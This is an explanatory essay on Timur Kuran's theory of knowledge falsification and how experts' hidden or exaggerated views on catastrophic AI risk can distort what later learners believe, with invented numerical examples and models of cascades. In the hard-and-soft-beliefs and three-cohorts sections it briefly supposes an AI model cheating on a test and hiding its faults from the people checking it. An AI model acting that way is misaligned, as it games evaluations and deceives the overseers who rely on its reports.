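# Knowledge falsification and the distortion of the public evidence base on AI risk

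## What is knowledge falsification?

Knowledge falsification is the misrepresentation of what one knows or believes under perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term as part of a theory about why people say things in public that they don't believe in private, and how this harms others. The theory is relevant to AI risk because most of what the public hears about it comes from experts, whom people on several sides of the debate distrust. Some think experts fear more than they admit, others think experts exaggerate dangers they privately doubt, and many think experts mostly say what they believe.

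Kuran starts with a dinner party. In the publisher's summary of *Private Truths, Public Lies* in Barnes & Noble's listing, a guest finds the food bland but tells the host how good it is. According to *Preference Falsification*, an unsigned set of reader's notes on the book, the host is the guest's employer, and the guest dislikes both the meal and the décor, compliments them anyway, and is glad to leave. The lie does little harm, but the host now believes something false and may well cook the same dish next time. Kuran described a similar case in *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), an episode of the radio programme and podcast Hidden Brain. Each guest at a gathering agrees to watch a film because the others seem to want to, though few or none of them do. They all thank the host, who will probably show a film at the next gathering too.

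### Preferences and the knowledge beneath them

Kuran calls what the guest conveys to the host a public preference. The private preference is "what he would express in the absence of social pressures", according to a passage of the book quoted by the economics website Econlib. Preference falsification is "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private ...". According to the newsletter post *Quick Take*, Kuran wrote in a 1987 paper that a person falsifies when the preference they declare in public differs from the one they would express in a secret ballot.

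The pressure can come from friends and colleagues as easily as from a government, and it can be partly imaginary. A guest who hides a criticism because they wrongly think the host cannot bear it is still falsifying. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient out of kindness is lying, but Kuran does not count this as falsification because the doctor is not hiding their own wishes.

Kuran set out the idea in two 1987 articles, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice" and "Preference Falsification, Policy Continuity and Collective Conservatism". In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran (1990) used it to challenge the assumption in economics that people's actions reveal what they want. Someone who joins a riot against the government reveals a preference for rioting over not rioting, but not necessarily for a new government, because staying on the sidelines may have looked dangerous. Similarly,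 a researcher who takes a job at an AI company reveals a preference for the job, but this doesn't show what they think of the risk. Kuran presented the full theory in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies: The Social Consequences of Preference Falsification*.

Of the book's four parts, "Distorting Knowledge" matters most for expert opinion. Kuran told Hidden Brain that preference falsification disguises the true preference "and also the information that underlies that preference". Disguising that information is knowledge falsification. Preferences rest on beliefs, so a person who hides a preference usually has to hide the beliefs as well. The guest who claims to love the dish cannot then say that it needed salt. Someone who pretends to favour import quotas has to argue for them and keep quiet about the arguments against them.

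Schoolwork is a simple example. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which more than 80 percent said they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views to align with their professors. An essay needs reasons, so these students must have written down reasons they did not find convincing. The figure deserves some caution because it counts anyone who had ever done this, and because, as a reader of the Econlib post pointed out, students who misrepresent their views to please professors might do the same for an interviewer.

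Experts may instead start by misstating a belief. When a journalist asks how likely a disaster is, a scientist can misstate their estimate without pretending to want anything. Everyday usage blurs the distinction between preferences and beliefs. Sunstein's *Preference Falsification* (2025), for example, sums up Kuran's idea as people not always saying what they prefer "(or believe)". People often misstate both at once. A professor who privately favours a halt to AI development but publicly opposes one will find it hard to keep that up without also describing the danger as small.

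### Catastrophic AI risk and the need for experts

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Two of the field's best-known scientists, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Other prominent researchers differ from them dramatically, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, points out. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome.)

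Hardly anyone can check a claim about AI catastrophe directly. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no past rate to look up, and the arguments depend on how future systems will behave. The companies that build present systems hold much of the evidence about them. Most people's beliefs on the subject are therefore soft, meaning they rest on what others seem to believe. Kuran thought false public statements do the most damage to private knowledge in this situation, where people get what they know from others, and the least where people have experience of their own.

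Such beliefs can shift noticeably after a single event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the anonymous answers of 89 people before and after a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent bracket to the 60–80 percent bracket. Before the event, they rated their confidence in their own estimates at 2.72 on a five-point scale. An audience with an initial average of about 50 percent is hardly representative of the public, and the poll cannot separate the effect of good arguments from that of persuasive speakers.

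People who were not part of the experts' discussions have to rely on the public record, meaning expert statements in papers, testimony, interviews, posts, company reports and surveys. Many of them are later learners, who form a view from that record without having seen the pressures the experts were under when they spoke.

One of those pressures comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without losing standing. The window is named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. It moves over time and may not match what people privately believe. An expert who thinks talk of extinction falls outside the window has a reason to avoid the word in front of legislators. Where alarm has become the respectable position, an expert who finds it overblown has a similar reason to keep quiet.

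### Four ways to misstate a belief

A researcher might privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and expect colleagues to find that figure cranky. The researcher could avoid that reaction in several ways, some bolder than others.

The boldest form of knowledge falsification is a false assertion. For example, a reporter asks a researcher about extinction from AI, and the researcher replies that it is science fiction and that no serious person loses sleep over it. Kuran's term clearly covers this case, because the researcher is contradicting their own belief out of concern for what colleagues would think.

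A milder option is to hedge. Asked the same question, the researcher says that the matter is deeply uncertain and that experts disagree. Both points are true, but the listener doesn't learn that the researcher has an estimate, let alone that it is 20 percent. Kuran's theory allows for this kind of partial falsification. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, explains it with a scale from 0 to 100, on which a person's real preference is 30 and the position that would earn the best treatment from others is 70. In Kuran's theory, the person weighs the outcome itself, the satisfaction of speaking honestly, and reputation. Someone who cares little about reputation says 30, while someone who cares about little else, and cannot affect the outcome anyway, says 70. Rasmusen expects most people to fall in between.

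Setting the outcome aside, suppose that the discomfort of dishonesty grows with the square of the distance from 30, while the damage to reputation grows with the square of the distance from 70 and counts *w* times as heavily. The least painful compromise is then (30 + 70*w*) / (1 + *w*). With equal weights the person says 50, and if reputation counts three times as much, 60. A listener who hears 60 cannot tell this person from someone who sincerely holds 60. So a hedge that conveys more doubt than the speaker feels is knowledge falsification in Kuran's sense, but it looks the same as honest doubt, which is common on a question this open.

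The researcher can also stress a lesser concern. For example, a legislative committee might ask about the gravest dangers of AI, and the researcher might talk for ten minutes about biased hiring software and faked videos. Everything the researcher says is true and sincere, so it is arguable whether this counts as knowledge falsification. One reason to count it is that Kuran describes falsification as an attempt to manage what others think of one's motives and dispositions, and the committee will reasonably conclude that this witness worries most about hiring software. But the researcher may have an ordinary reason to pick the nearer problem, such as that the committee can do something about it. The answer depends on why the researcher chose the topic, which readers can't tell from the transcript.

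Silence is the weakest of the four courses. Colleagues circulate an open letter about extinction risk, and the researcher agrees with every word but does not sign. This leaves a gap in the record, whereas the other three courses add something misleading to it. Kuran separates falsification from self-censorship. He told Hidden Brain that falsification is "not simply going quiet", since it can mean joining the conversation on the side one privately opposes. Yet in the same interview he gave an example of people going quiet. His economics department at the University of Southern California was under pressure to hire more women. Most members were willing, but some privately worried that deciding in advance to hire a woman would sacrifice quality, and nobody raised the worry in the department meeting. Perhaps silence counts as falsification when others will take it for assent, as they do in a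 meeting that is about to decide. An unsigned letter is more ambiguous, because people have many reasons for not signing.

An expert with the opposite problem can do all four. For example, someone at an AI safety institute who has come to think the danger negligible can tell a reporter that time is running out, say that nobody can rule out the worst, dwell on the few findings that still look worrying, or say nothing when a colleague gives an alarming figure. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how a perception can reinforce itself, seeming more plausible the more often people voice it. In their account, people endorse the perception partly because they learn from others and partly to protect their reputations. Nothing in that mechanism makes people more likely to play a risk down than to play it up.

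### Error, disagreement, self-deception and confidentiality

Kuran's theory is easy to overapply. Social pressure is one reason a statement can mislead or conflict with what other experts say, but there are others, and different reasons leave different evidence.

Falsification shows when the same person says one thing to a spouse or in an anonymous survey and another on the record, or changes position when the pressure lifts and no new evidence has come in. A change of position is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new position may also be a response to social pressure. Kuran told Hidden Brain that after communism fell in Czechoslovakia, a New York Times correspondent went to Prague to find out how the Communists were faring and could not find any. People who had built careers in the party now said they had only played along. Many surely had, but by then everyone had a reason to say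 so. Similarly, an AI researcher who leaves a company and says they were afraid all along may finally be telling the truth, or may be adapting to the views of new friends.

An expert who is honestly wrong says the same thing in private and in public. When the evidence changes, the expert revises the claim and usually explains what changed. There is also no particular reason for honest mistakes to match what is convenient to say, although experts who rely on the same faulty data can make the same mistake.

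When experts disagree sincerely, both views and the reasons for them appear in the public record, and the split should be about the same if they answer anonymously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers an explanation of this kind for the divide over AI, finding that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, experts can disagree widely without anyone hiding their views. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the research.

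People who copy one another's views can also agree sincerely. Rasmusen mentions diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person order for the group because they trust that person's judgment. An AI researcher who adopts a respected colleague's risk estimate for the same reason is not falsifying anything, though a reader who counts the two estimates as independent will be misled. Rasmusen also describes people who exaggerate or soften a position to sway a decision, even when this does some harm to their reputation. An expert who inflates a risk estimate to get a law passed does misstate a belief, but the motive is not the fear of disapproval that Kuran had in mind.

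Self-deception is harder to detect. Someone whose salary, friends and self-respect depend on AI being safe may come to believe that it is, and someone whose standing depends on AI being dangerous may come to believe that instead. Their public statements then match their private beliefs, so an anonymous survey won't reveal the bias. It may still show up as a pattern in which people with similar information but different incentives reach different conclusions. Even that pattern is ambiguous, because people also choose employers based on what they already believe.

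When information is lawfully confidential, outsiders can often tell that something is being withheld. An employee who says "I can't discuss unreleased models" tells them this and roughly what the information concerns. If the employee then offers reassurance that the confidential facts contradict, that goes beyond keeping a secret. Whether it is also knowledge falsification depends on the motive. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a present or former employee to criticise the company, is a harder case. It restricts opinions as well as facts, and when the clause is itself secret, outsiders do not even know that something is being withheld.

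## How can insincere statements change what later learners sincerely believe?

An expert who hides a belief still holds it, but people who learn from that expert's public statements may never form the belief, and what they later say in public is then sincere. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, explained how a whole society can lose an idea this way. When people misstate their beliefs under social pressure, public discussion becomes poorer, and so does people's private knowledge, since they get much of it from that discussion. In the extreme case, an idea that many people once held but dared not voice stops occurring to anyone.

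### Hard and soft beliefs

The argument depends on a distinction between hard and soft beliefs. A hard belief rests on direct observation, inference or analysis. A soft belief rests only on social proof, which means treating other people's apparent belief in something as a reason to believe it. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on a test has a hard belief that it cheats. A reporter who thinks the model is safe because the engineers seem relaxed has a soft belief. Soft beliefs are often true, and the engineer's hard belief could be false, since she may have misread the test. But if the engineers turned out to be only pretending to be relaxed, the reporter would have no reason left to think the model is safe.

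Most of what anyone believes is soft. The blog post *Beyond Preference Falsification* goes further and claims that even scientific knowledge becomes soft once it leaves the scientists who proposed and accepted a theory. That is too sweeping, because a student who reworks a proof or reruns an experiment makes the belief hard again. Trusting a forecaster because of their past successes is an in-between case, since it means relying on another person's opinion, but on the basis of evidence. Still, the post is right that expertise in one area doesn't make a person's other beliefs hard. A researcher who spends every day making models run faster may never have worked through the arguments about losing control of them, and may just adopt the prevailing opinion in the field.

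### From unthinkable to unthought

Rasmusen traces the terms "unthinkable" and "unthought" to Mohammed Arkoun, a scholar of Islamic thought. An unthinkable idea is one that people hold but dare not voice, because others would consider them immoral or uncivil. An unthought idea no longer occurs to anyone. Kuran described two mechanisms by which an unthinkable idea becomes unthought.

One mechanism works within a single generation. Nobody has time to examine every question, so people settle many of them by social proof. When some people hide an unpopular belief, it looks rarer than it is. People with no firm view take this as a sign that there is little reason to believe it, and some who held it loosely give it up, which makes it look rarer still. People who hide a belief also hide their reasons for it, so the arguments for it disappear from public discussion, and anyone who wants to think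 the matter through has fewer arguments to consider.

In a conformity experiment that Rasmusen cites from Kuran's book, Solomon Asch asked subjects an easy question about which lines were the same length. When confederates of the experimenter gave a wrong answer first, 32 percent of the real subjects repeated it. These subjects could see the lines, so the experiment is better evidence that people misstate their hard beliefs than that they lose them. But most people have no such direct evidence on a question like the long-run danger of AI.

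Learry Gagné, writing in 2007 about why people comply with social norms, argued that people underestimate others' motives for keeping what they know to themselves, and so readily accept a belief that looks widespread. A student may know why they kept quiet in a seminar and still assume that everyone else had nothing to say. Gagné added that people who give one another reasons to hide what they know also keep one another from noticing how they deceive themselves. Whether a careful reader can correct for this depends on how much the reader knows about who is holding back.

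The other mechanism works between generations. People tend not to think about matters that their forebears treated as settled, and children learn only those of their parents' views that the parents felt safe to express. If the parents disliked an institution but never criticised it, the children grow up with the institution without hearing the complaints. They may then support it sincerely, and would continue to even if every penalty for criticism disappeared.

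Kuran thought an idea is more likely to vanish when no one still defends it publicly than when a few people do, and more likely in a closed society than in one open to outside influence. On both counts, the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe and the idea that it won't both seem fairly unlikely to vanish, since each has well-known public defenders. A narrower worry or doubt could still disappear within one company or university department.

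### The Indian caste system

Kuran's main historical case is the Indian caste system, which divides people by birth into ranked groups that traditionally determined their occupations. In *Preference Falsification, Policy Continuity and Collective Conservatism*, Kuran (1987) tried to explain why the lowest castes were among the system's most committed supporters. His model distinguishes private from public preferences and private from public beliefs. In it, a society's choices feed back into what its members privately believe and want. The 1995 book returns to caste in its chapters on distorted knowledge, alongside East European communism and affirmative action in the United States.

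The economist George Akerlof attributed the survival of caste to economic penalties. If a firm gave an Untouchable a job reserved for a higher caste, it lost customers, so nobody could afford to break the rules alone. Kuran added that Indians who criticised caste also risked punishment, often from members of their own caste, and that the lower castes took part in the punishment too. People with doubts therefore hid them from one another and could not find out how many others would have joined them in seeking change.

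The doctrine of karma gave people a reason to accept their position, since it taught that a person who fulfils the duties of their caste will be reborn into a higher one, and a person who rebels will be reborn into a lower one. Doubters had to speak as if they believed this, so children often heard the doctrine but seldom heard anyone question it. In a passage quoted in Cass Sunstein's review of the book in *The New Republic*, Kuran writes that Hindu ideology "has contributed to the untouchables' acceptance of their deprivations as fair". Open criticism of caste spread in the nineteenth century, as growing numbers of Indians encountered European ideas of democracy, liberalism and socialism. In the twentieth century, India introduced quotas in education and employment for the lowest castes.

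The best-supported part of this account is that people hid their doubts. Many ethnographers found low-ranked Indians who told close friends that they doubted karma or did not believe in it. Critics could meet resistance even from reformers. In December 1935, an anti-caste organisation in Lahore invited B. R. Ambedkar to speak at its 1936 conference, but withdrew the invitation after reading his speech in advance and finding it too controversial. Ambedkar published the speech in 1936 as *Annihilation of Caste*.

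However, Indians who confessed their doubts about karma to friends still had those doubts, so disbelief was unthinkable for them in Kuran's sense but not unthought. Many others sincerely believed in karma, but it is hard to show that falsification was the cause, because parents who believed in it would have raised children who believed in it too, without anyone hiding anything. The timing of the reform movement is also ambiguous. It fits the theory that Indians needed outside ideas to see what was wrong with caste, but colonial rule was changing the country's law and economy in the same period. The caste system had also already survived centuries of contact with Islam and Christianity, so Indians had long had examples of another way to live.

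There are also rival explanations. *Caste in Stone*, a chapter on what standard economics leaves out, presents evidence that caste identities influence how people see themselves. Someone raised to see themselves as lowly might accept a low place without inferring anything from their neighbours' apparent views. Kuran did not design his case studies to separate such explanations. According to a review of his book in the ProQuest database, they come "entirely from secondary materials", so the caste chapters show how his theory could explain other scholars' findings.

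Communism in Eastern Europe provides better evidence because party leaders measured private opinion at the time, using anonymous surveys whose results they treated as state secrets. The surveys, which surfaced later, show far more doubt about communism than people expressed in public. But they also show substantial belief in the efficiency of socialist institutions, until faith in the system plummeted after 1985.

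Both findings fit Kuran's theory. Because citizens hid their complaints, they rarely heard one another's, and many thought better of the system than they otherwise would have. Even most of the open dissidents remained committed to some form of socialism until Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s, and they were probably sincere, since they had already accepted the risk of punishment. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who spent decades trying to reform his country's economy, wrote in 1986 that the early reformers, himself included, had been naive about what reform could achieve. Propaganda and schooling could also have produced these sincere beliefs, and the surveys cannot separate their effects from the effect of hidden complaints.

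### When speaking up looks like disloyalty

Kuran's two mechanisms lead towards false agreement, but hidden beliefs can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) argues that people who hear an argument about a sensitive issue decide whether to trust the speaker by asking what kind of person would say such a thing. Speakers know this and edit what they say.

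Loury, also an economist, argued that the people most faithful to a community's values are usually the ones who most want to remain in good standing. If the community shuns anyone whose speech offends those values, a person who speaks offensively anyway is less likely than average to share them, so listeners are right to be suspicious. Their suspicion gives faithful members with doubts a reason to keep quiet. As those members fall silent, more of the remaining speakers are unfaithful, and the suspicion becomes more accurate. Professing good intentions doesn't help, because listeners now take an opening such as "Some of my best friends are" mainly as a warning that an offensive remark will follow.

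One of Loury's examples is the campaign in the 1980s for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents who strongly opposed apartheid may have doubted that selling would help. But students would have taken their doubts as indifference to racism, so Loury thinks these presidents gave in early. Open resistance came increasingly from people with no record of supporting progressive causes, though a few well-known liberals resisted too.

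To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 40 university presidents doubt the policy, and 30 of them care deeply about ending apartheid. If all 40 speak, 75 percent of the doubters students hear care about the cause. If all 10 of the indifferent presidents speak but only 3 of the committed ones do, that share falls to 3 of 13, or 23 percent. Someone who reads the debate years later will associate the doubts with people who did not care about ending apartheid, and may dismiss the arguments for that reason. Loury claimed only that universities adopted the policy without a full debate, not that it was a mistake.

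The same reasoning explains how debates come to look polarised. Loury compared moderates, who keep quiet so that others won't mistake them for zealots, to people who hoard good coins while bad ones circulate. In a group of 100 AI researchers, 20 might be sure of disaster, 20 sure there is no danger, and 60 somewhere in between. If the 60 keep quiet, a later learner will see two equal camps and conclude that hardly anyone is in the middle, when in fact most are.

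Loury's most worrying point concerns research, because it means that hard beliefs can be distorted too. In 1976, the president and other prominent members of the American Sociological Association tried to have the sociologist James Coleman censured after he found that citywide busing to desegregate schools caused white families to leave. Loury says Coleman was right. If reviewers scrutinize unpopular findings more severely than welcome ones, the published evidence will lean towards what the community expects. A student who carefully works through that evidence will then reach a biased conclusion, even without relying on social proof.

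Loury offered these episodes as illustrations and did not measure how often such episodes happen. They also come from disputes about race and other moral questions, where listeners have a strong reason to ask about a speaker's values. The model applies to a technical estimate of AI risk only if people treat the estimate as a sign of which side someone is on.

### Three cohorts of students

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, three cohorts of 100 machine-learning students start their studies a few years apart.

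Everyone in the first cohort spends months testing models, and 40 of them come to worry that a more capable system could learn to hide its faults from the people checking it. Their supervisors dismiss this as science fiction. The students want good references, so they write their theses about speed and accuracy, and only 4 of the 40 mention the worry in public.

The second cohort reads those theses and attends the same seminars. This time 25 of the 100 students look into the question for themselves, and 10 of them become worried, the same rate as before. The other 75 rely on the opinions their predecessors expressed. Since only 4 in 100 predecessors voiced any worry, about 3 of the 75 become worried. That makes 13 worried students, compared with 40 in the first cohort. Most of the other 87 would say, even in an anonymous survey, that there was little cause for concern. Their reasoning is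 sensible enough, since the people who knew these systems best did not seem worried.

If again only one in ten of the worried students speaks up, the third cohort hears from about one person. The question no longer comes up in courses, and only 5 students happen to investigate it. Two of them become worried, along with perhaps one of the students who didn't investigate. The others who didn't investigate are unworried because they have never considered the danger, not because they judged it to be small.

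Social proof alone reduces worry to the level that independent investigation can sustain. Worry approaches zero only if people also stop investigating what seems settled. If 25 students in the third cohort had still looked into the question, about 11 would have been worried, and the number would have stayed close to that in every later cohort.

The example also works in reverse. Suppose the students attend a programme where funding and friendships go to people who fear a catastrophe. Everyone in the first cohort investigates, and only 10 conclude that a catastrophe is likely. Half of the other 90 claim to agree, so 55 students voice alarm. In the second cohort, the students who go by visible opinion assume these statements are sincere, and about 44 are sincerely alarmed. In the third cohort, about 69 are. If this continues in later cohorts, it will occur to fewer and fewer people that the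 danger might be small.

| Cohort | Students who investigate | Hidden worry: hold it | Hidden worry: voice it | Exaggerated worry: hold it | Exaggerated worry: voice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 55 |
| Second | 25 | 13 | 1 | 44 | 72 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 0 | 69 | 84 |

Kuran and Sunstein described how real fears can grow in a similar way, often with help from "availability entrepreneurs", activists who try to shape public discussion to spread a perception that advances their agenda. The result may be good or bad for society. *Controlling Availability Cascades* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2012), a later version of the argument, mentions mass anxiety about foods with no scientifically confirmed health hazards.

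Exaggeration may be easier to correct than silence, because people don't study a danger they have never heard of. Those who hear about one have a reason to study it, and some will find that it is smaller than they were told. But if researchers who find little danger have trouble publishing, Loury's bias in the evidence will work against the correction. And for AI, the absence of a catastrophe so far does little to reassure people who fear more advanced systems.

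### Weak points in the argument

The example assumes that falsifiers keep their private beliefs and mislead only other people, but they may also persuade themselves. Many psychologists think that people who say one thing and believe another feel discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, and relieve it by changing the belief. According to an AI-generated abstract, Jon Elster's 1996 review of the book contrasts this explanation of belief change with social proof. If dissonance is the main cause, the people who made the insincere statements should change their minds more than those who heard them, whereas social proof predicts the reverse. In the example, dissonance would already have reduced worry in the first cohort, so an anonymous survey would underestimate how many students had ever been worried.

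The same abstract credits Elster with insisting on the difference between pressure from peers and coercion by the state. The difference matters for later learners because everyone under a dictatorship knows that people may be lying about politics, so listeners can be on their guard. The pressure in a university department is much harder to see from outside, so a newcomer is more likely to believe what people say there. If so, evidence from communist Europe may understate how much peer pressure can mislead people in a free country.

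Sunstein raises a more basic objection in his review. Kuran treats private views as genuine and public ones as distorted, but private views are social products too. A researcher's private fear of AI may come from films, and a private lack of fear may come from a cheerful family. Private views are also hard to measure, because people's answers depend on context. Rasmusen cites a survey from Kuran's book in which 46 percent of white Americans called black people "irresponsible" when asked after a question about affirmative action, but only 23 percent did when asked before it. So a hidden belief isn't necessarily correct, and society is sometimes better off without it.

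People also abandon ideas because they find the objections convincing. In that case, later learners should be able to find those objections. If an idea disappeared and nobody published a serious reply to it, suppression becomes more plausible, although people may also have lost interest. A published reply doesn't rule out suppression either, because someone under pressure can write a reply they don't believe.

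Historians of the distant past usually have nothing like the secret communist surveys. They have what people wrote for others to read, which falsification distorts, and the poorest people often left no writing at all. This makes it too easy to claim that any vanished idea was suppressed. A historian needs diaries, private letters or other confidential evidence to show that people held the idea while nobody voiced it.

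Private conversation can also preserve an idea. The three cohorts in the example learn only from public statements, but real students share offices and go drinking with older colleagues, who may tell them what they left out of their own theses. This helps people inside the field much more than it helps journalists or legislators.

Finally, direct evidence can bring a lost idea back. A student in the third cohort who catches a model concealing a fault has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on what earlier students said. This limits how long a false consensus can last on questions that people can test, but less so where the evidence is indirect or only a few companies have access to it. Kuran also warned that a consensus doesn't necessarily weaken as soon as private opinion turns against it. At first, more people may start hiding what they think, so for a while many could again share the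 student's worry while few voice it.

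## Can readers correct for experts who hold back?

The students in the three cohorts took public statements at face value. Readers who know that some experts hide their worries can allow for it, much as an employer allows for inflated praise in a reference letter. How well they can do this depends mainly on how much they know about the hiding.

### Ten experts and three warnings

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is either high or low, and ten experts have examined the evidence. Each expert is privately worried with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Three of the ten say publicly that they are worried.

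A reader can weigh this record with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the risk is high, so a ratio above 1 supports high risk and one below 1 supports low risk. The reader multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio to get their new odds.

One reader assumes that all ten experts are candid. On that assumption, an expert is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely to voice worry if the risk is high as if it is low, and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times as likely to stay silent. Three warnings and seven silences give a combined likelihood ratio of 3³ × 0.5⁷ = 0.21. If the reader started at even odds, they now put the chance of high risk at 17 percent.

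Another reader knows that half of the worried experts keep quiet. The suppression rate, meaning the share of experts holding a view who do not state it in public, is 0.5. An expert now voices worry with probability 0.3 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. A warning is still 3 times as probable under high risk, so it counts for as much as before. But silence is now only weak evidence of low risk, because it is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times as probable under high risk as under low risk. The combined ratio for three warnings and seven silences is 3³ × (0.7/0.9)⁷ = 4.65, which takes this reader from even odds to an 82 percent probability that the risk is high.

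A third reader thinks suppression rates of 0 and 0.5 are equally likely. This reader has to average the probabilities of seeing three warnings, not the two ratios:

| Suppression rate | Chance of three warnings if risk is high | Chance of three warnings if risk is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 20.1% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 5.7% | 4.65 |
| 0 or 0.5, equally likely | 15.5% | 12.9% | 1.20 |

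The third reader starts at even odds and moves only to 54 percent, because three warnings are about what one would expect if the risk is high and many experts stay silent, or if the risk is low and none do.

More experts would help this reader, but only because they have narrowed the suppression rate to two values. If 300 out of 1,000 experts voiced worry, only a high risk with half the worried experts silent would fit. More experts wouldn't help a reader who has no idea of the rate. If 200 out of 1,000 voiced worry, the result would fit both a low risk with full candour and a high risk with two-thirds of the worried experts silent. To tell these apart, the reader needs separate evidence about the suppression rate.

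All these figures assume independence, meaning that for a given level of risk, one expert's belief and decision to speak are unrelated to another's. If the seven quiet experts had all adopted one colleague's opinion, the reader who trusts their candour should count their silence once, and the ratio would be 3³ × 0.5 = 13.5 instead of 0.21.

The figures are also calculated with the same suppression rate whether the risk is high or low. Suppose four in five worried experts kept quiet when the risk was high, perhaps because their employers had more to lose, and none did when it was low. The probability that an expert voiced worry would then be 0.12 if the risk was high and 0.2 if it was low, so each warning would be evidence that the risk was low.

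Exaggeration works the same way, except that it weakens the evidence from warnings rather than from silence. Suppose that every worried expert speaks up, half of the unworried ones claim to be worried too, and six of the ten voice worry. A reader who assumes candour gets a likelihood ratio of 3⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 46, which is strong evidence of high risk. But with this much exaggeration, experts voice worry with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, so a warning is only 1.33 times as probable under high risk. A reader who knows this gets 1.33⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.35, which points to low risk. A reader who thinks candour and this much exaggeration are equally likely gets about 1.3.

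### When everyone shades the truth equally

Readers of reference letters correct for inflated praise fairly well because they know roughly how much most referees inflate it. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), the economist Luca Braghieri works out when this kind of correction can succeed. He treats the pressure to say acceptable things as a concern for social image, and tests the idea on students.

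In the model, a person holds a private position on a numbered scale and announces a position in public. Higher positions earn more esteem. The person's payoff is

*ς* × *s* × *r* × *E* − *c*

where *E* is the audience's estimate of the person's private position after hearing the statement, *s* is how sensitive the topic is, *r* is the share of the audience that will hear about the statement, and *ς* is how much this person cares about their image. The cost of lying, *c*, grows with the distance between the statement and the truth. The audience is not naive, since it forms its estimate knowing that people have a reason to overstate.

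If the topic is dull enough or the audience small enough, everyone tells the truth. Above a certain level of pressure, some people overstate, always in the approved direction. Braghieri proves that a careful audience doesn't have to lose any information when this happens. If everyone cares equally about their image, everyone may overstate by one point, and listeners can subtract that point.

If people differ in how much they care about what others think, no such correction can fully recover their private views, because a sincere 7 looks the same as a 5 inflated to a 7. Braghieri calls this scrambling. Information is also lost through pooling, when people with different private views all make the same statement, for instance because they have reached the top of the scale.

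If a reader knew that every employee of an AI company publicly gave half their private estimate of catastrophic AI risk, the reader could double the published figures. But if only some employees halve their estimates, a published 10 percent could reflect a private estimate of 10 or 20 percent, and the reader can't tell which without knowing the person.

*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker, but who the decision maker suspects might be biased towards one option. If the adviser cares enough about not looking biased, their advice conveys no information in equilibrium. An AI researcher with good evidence of danger who fears that officials will take them for an alarmist could be in this position, and so could one with good evidence of safety who fears looking like a company's mouthpiece.

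### A false consensus without gullible readers

Experts also read one another, so early statements influence later ones. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) models how this can lead a whole group to a false conclusion. It focuses on cases such as the Dreyfus affair in France, where the innocent Alfred Dreyfus was condemned as a traitor while crowds applauded the real spy. But the model applies to any question on which one answer brings a social reward.

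In the model, one of two accounts is true, and people take turns endorsing one of them. Each person has some private evidence and can see every earlier endorsement, but not the evidence behind it. Endorsing the true account gives a payoff of 1. Endorsing the favoured account gives an extra payoff *v*, between 0 and 1, whether or not it is true.

Someone who thinks the rival account is true with probability *p* expects a payoff of *p* from endorsing it and 1 − *p* + *v* from endorsing the favoured one. They therefore endorse the rival account only if *p* is at least (1 + *v*)/2. With *v* = 0.2 the threshold is 60 percent, so a person who is 55 percent sure of the rival account still endorses the favoured one.

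Raising *v*, the reward for endorsing the favoured account, makes people readier to endorse it, which makes a false consensus on that account easier to reach. But because listeners know about the reward, each such endorsement also becomes weaker evidence, and each endorsement of the rival becomes stronger evidence. This discounting may not cancel out the temptation to endorse the favoured account.

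Usually, the record ends up leaning so far one way that even the strongest private evidence wouldn't change what the next person says. From then on, in what economists call a cascade, everyone endorses the same account and listeners learn nothing more from the endorsements.

Suppose the two accounts start out equally likely, and nobody's private evidence is more than *R* = 3 times as probable under one account as under the other. Without a reward, learning stops when the odds reach 3 to 1 in either direction, so a consensus is right 75 percent of the time. With *v* = 0.2, a consensus on the favoured account forms once the odds reach only 2 to 1 in its favour, because even the strongest evidence for the rival would then bring a person only to the 60 percent threshold. A consensus on the rival needs odds of 4.5 to 1 in the rival's favour.

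In the paper's formulas, *k* = (1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*), which is 1.5 here. If the rival account is true, the chance of a false consensus on the favoured one is (*kR* − 1)/(*R*² − 1) = 3.5/8, or about 44 percent. The chance that a consensus on the favoured account is correct is *R*/(*R* + *k*) = 3/4.5, or about 67 percent.

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus on the favoured account, if the rival is true | 25% | 44% |
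| False consensus on the rival account, if the favoured one is true | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reliability of a consensus on the favoured account | 75% | 67% |
| Reliability of a consensus on the rival account | 75% | 82% |

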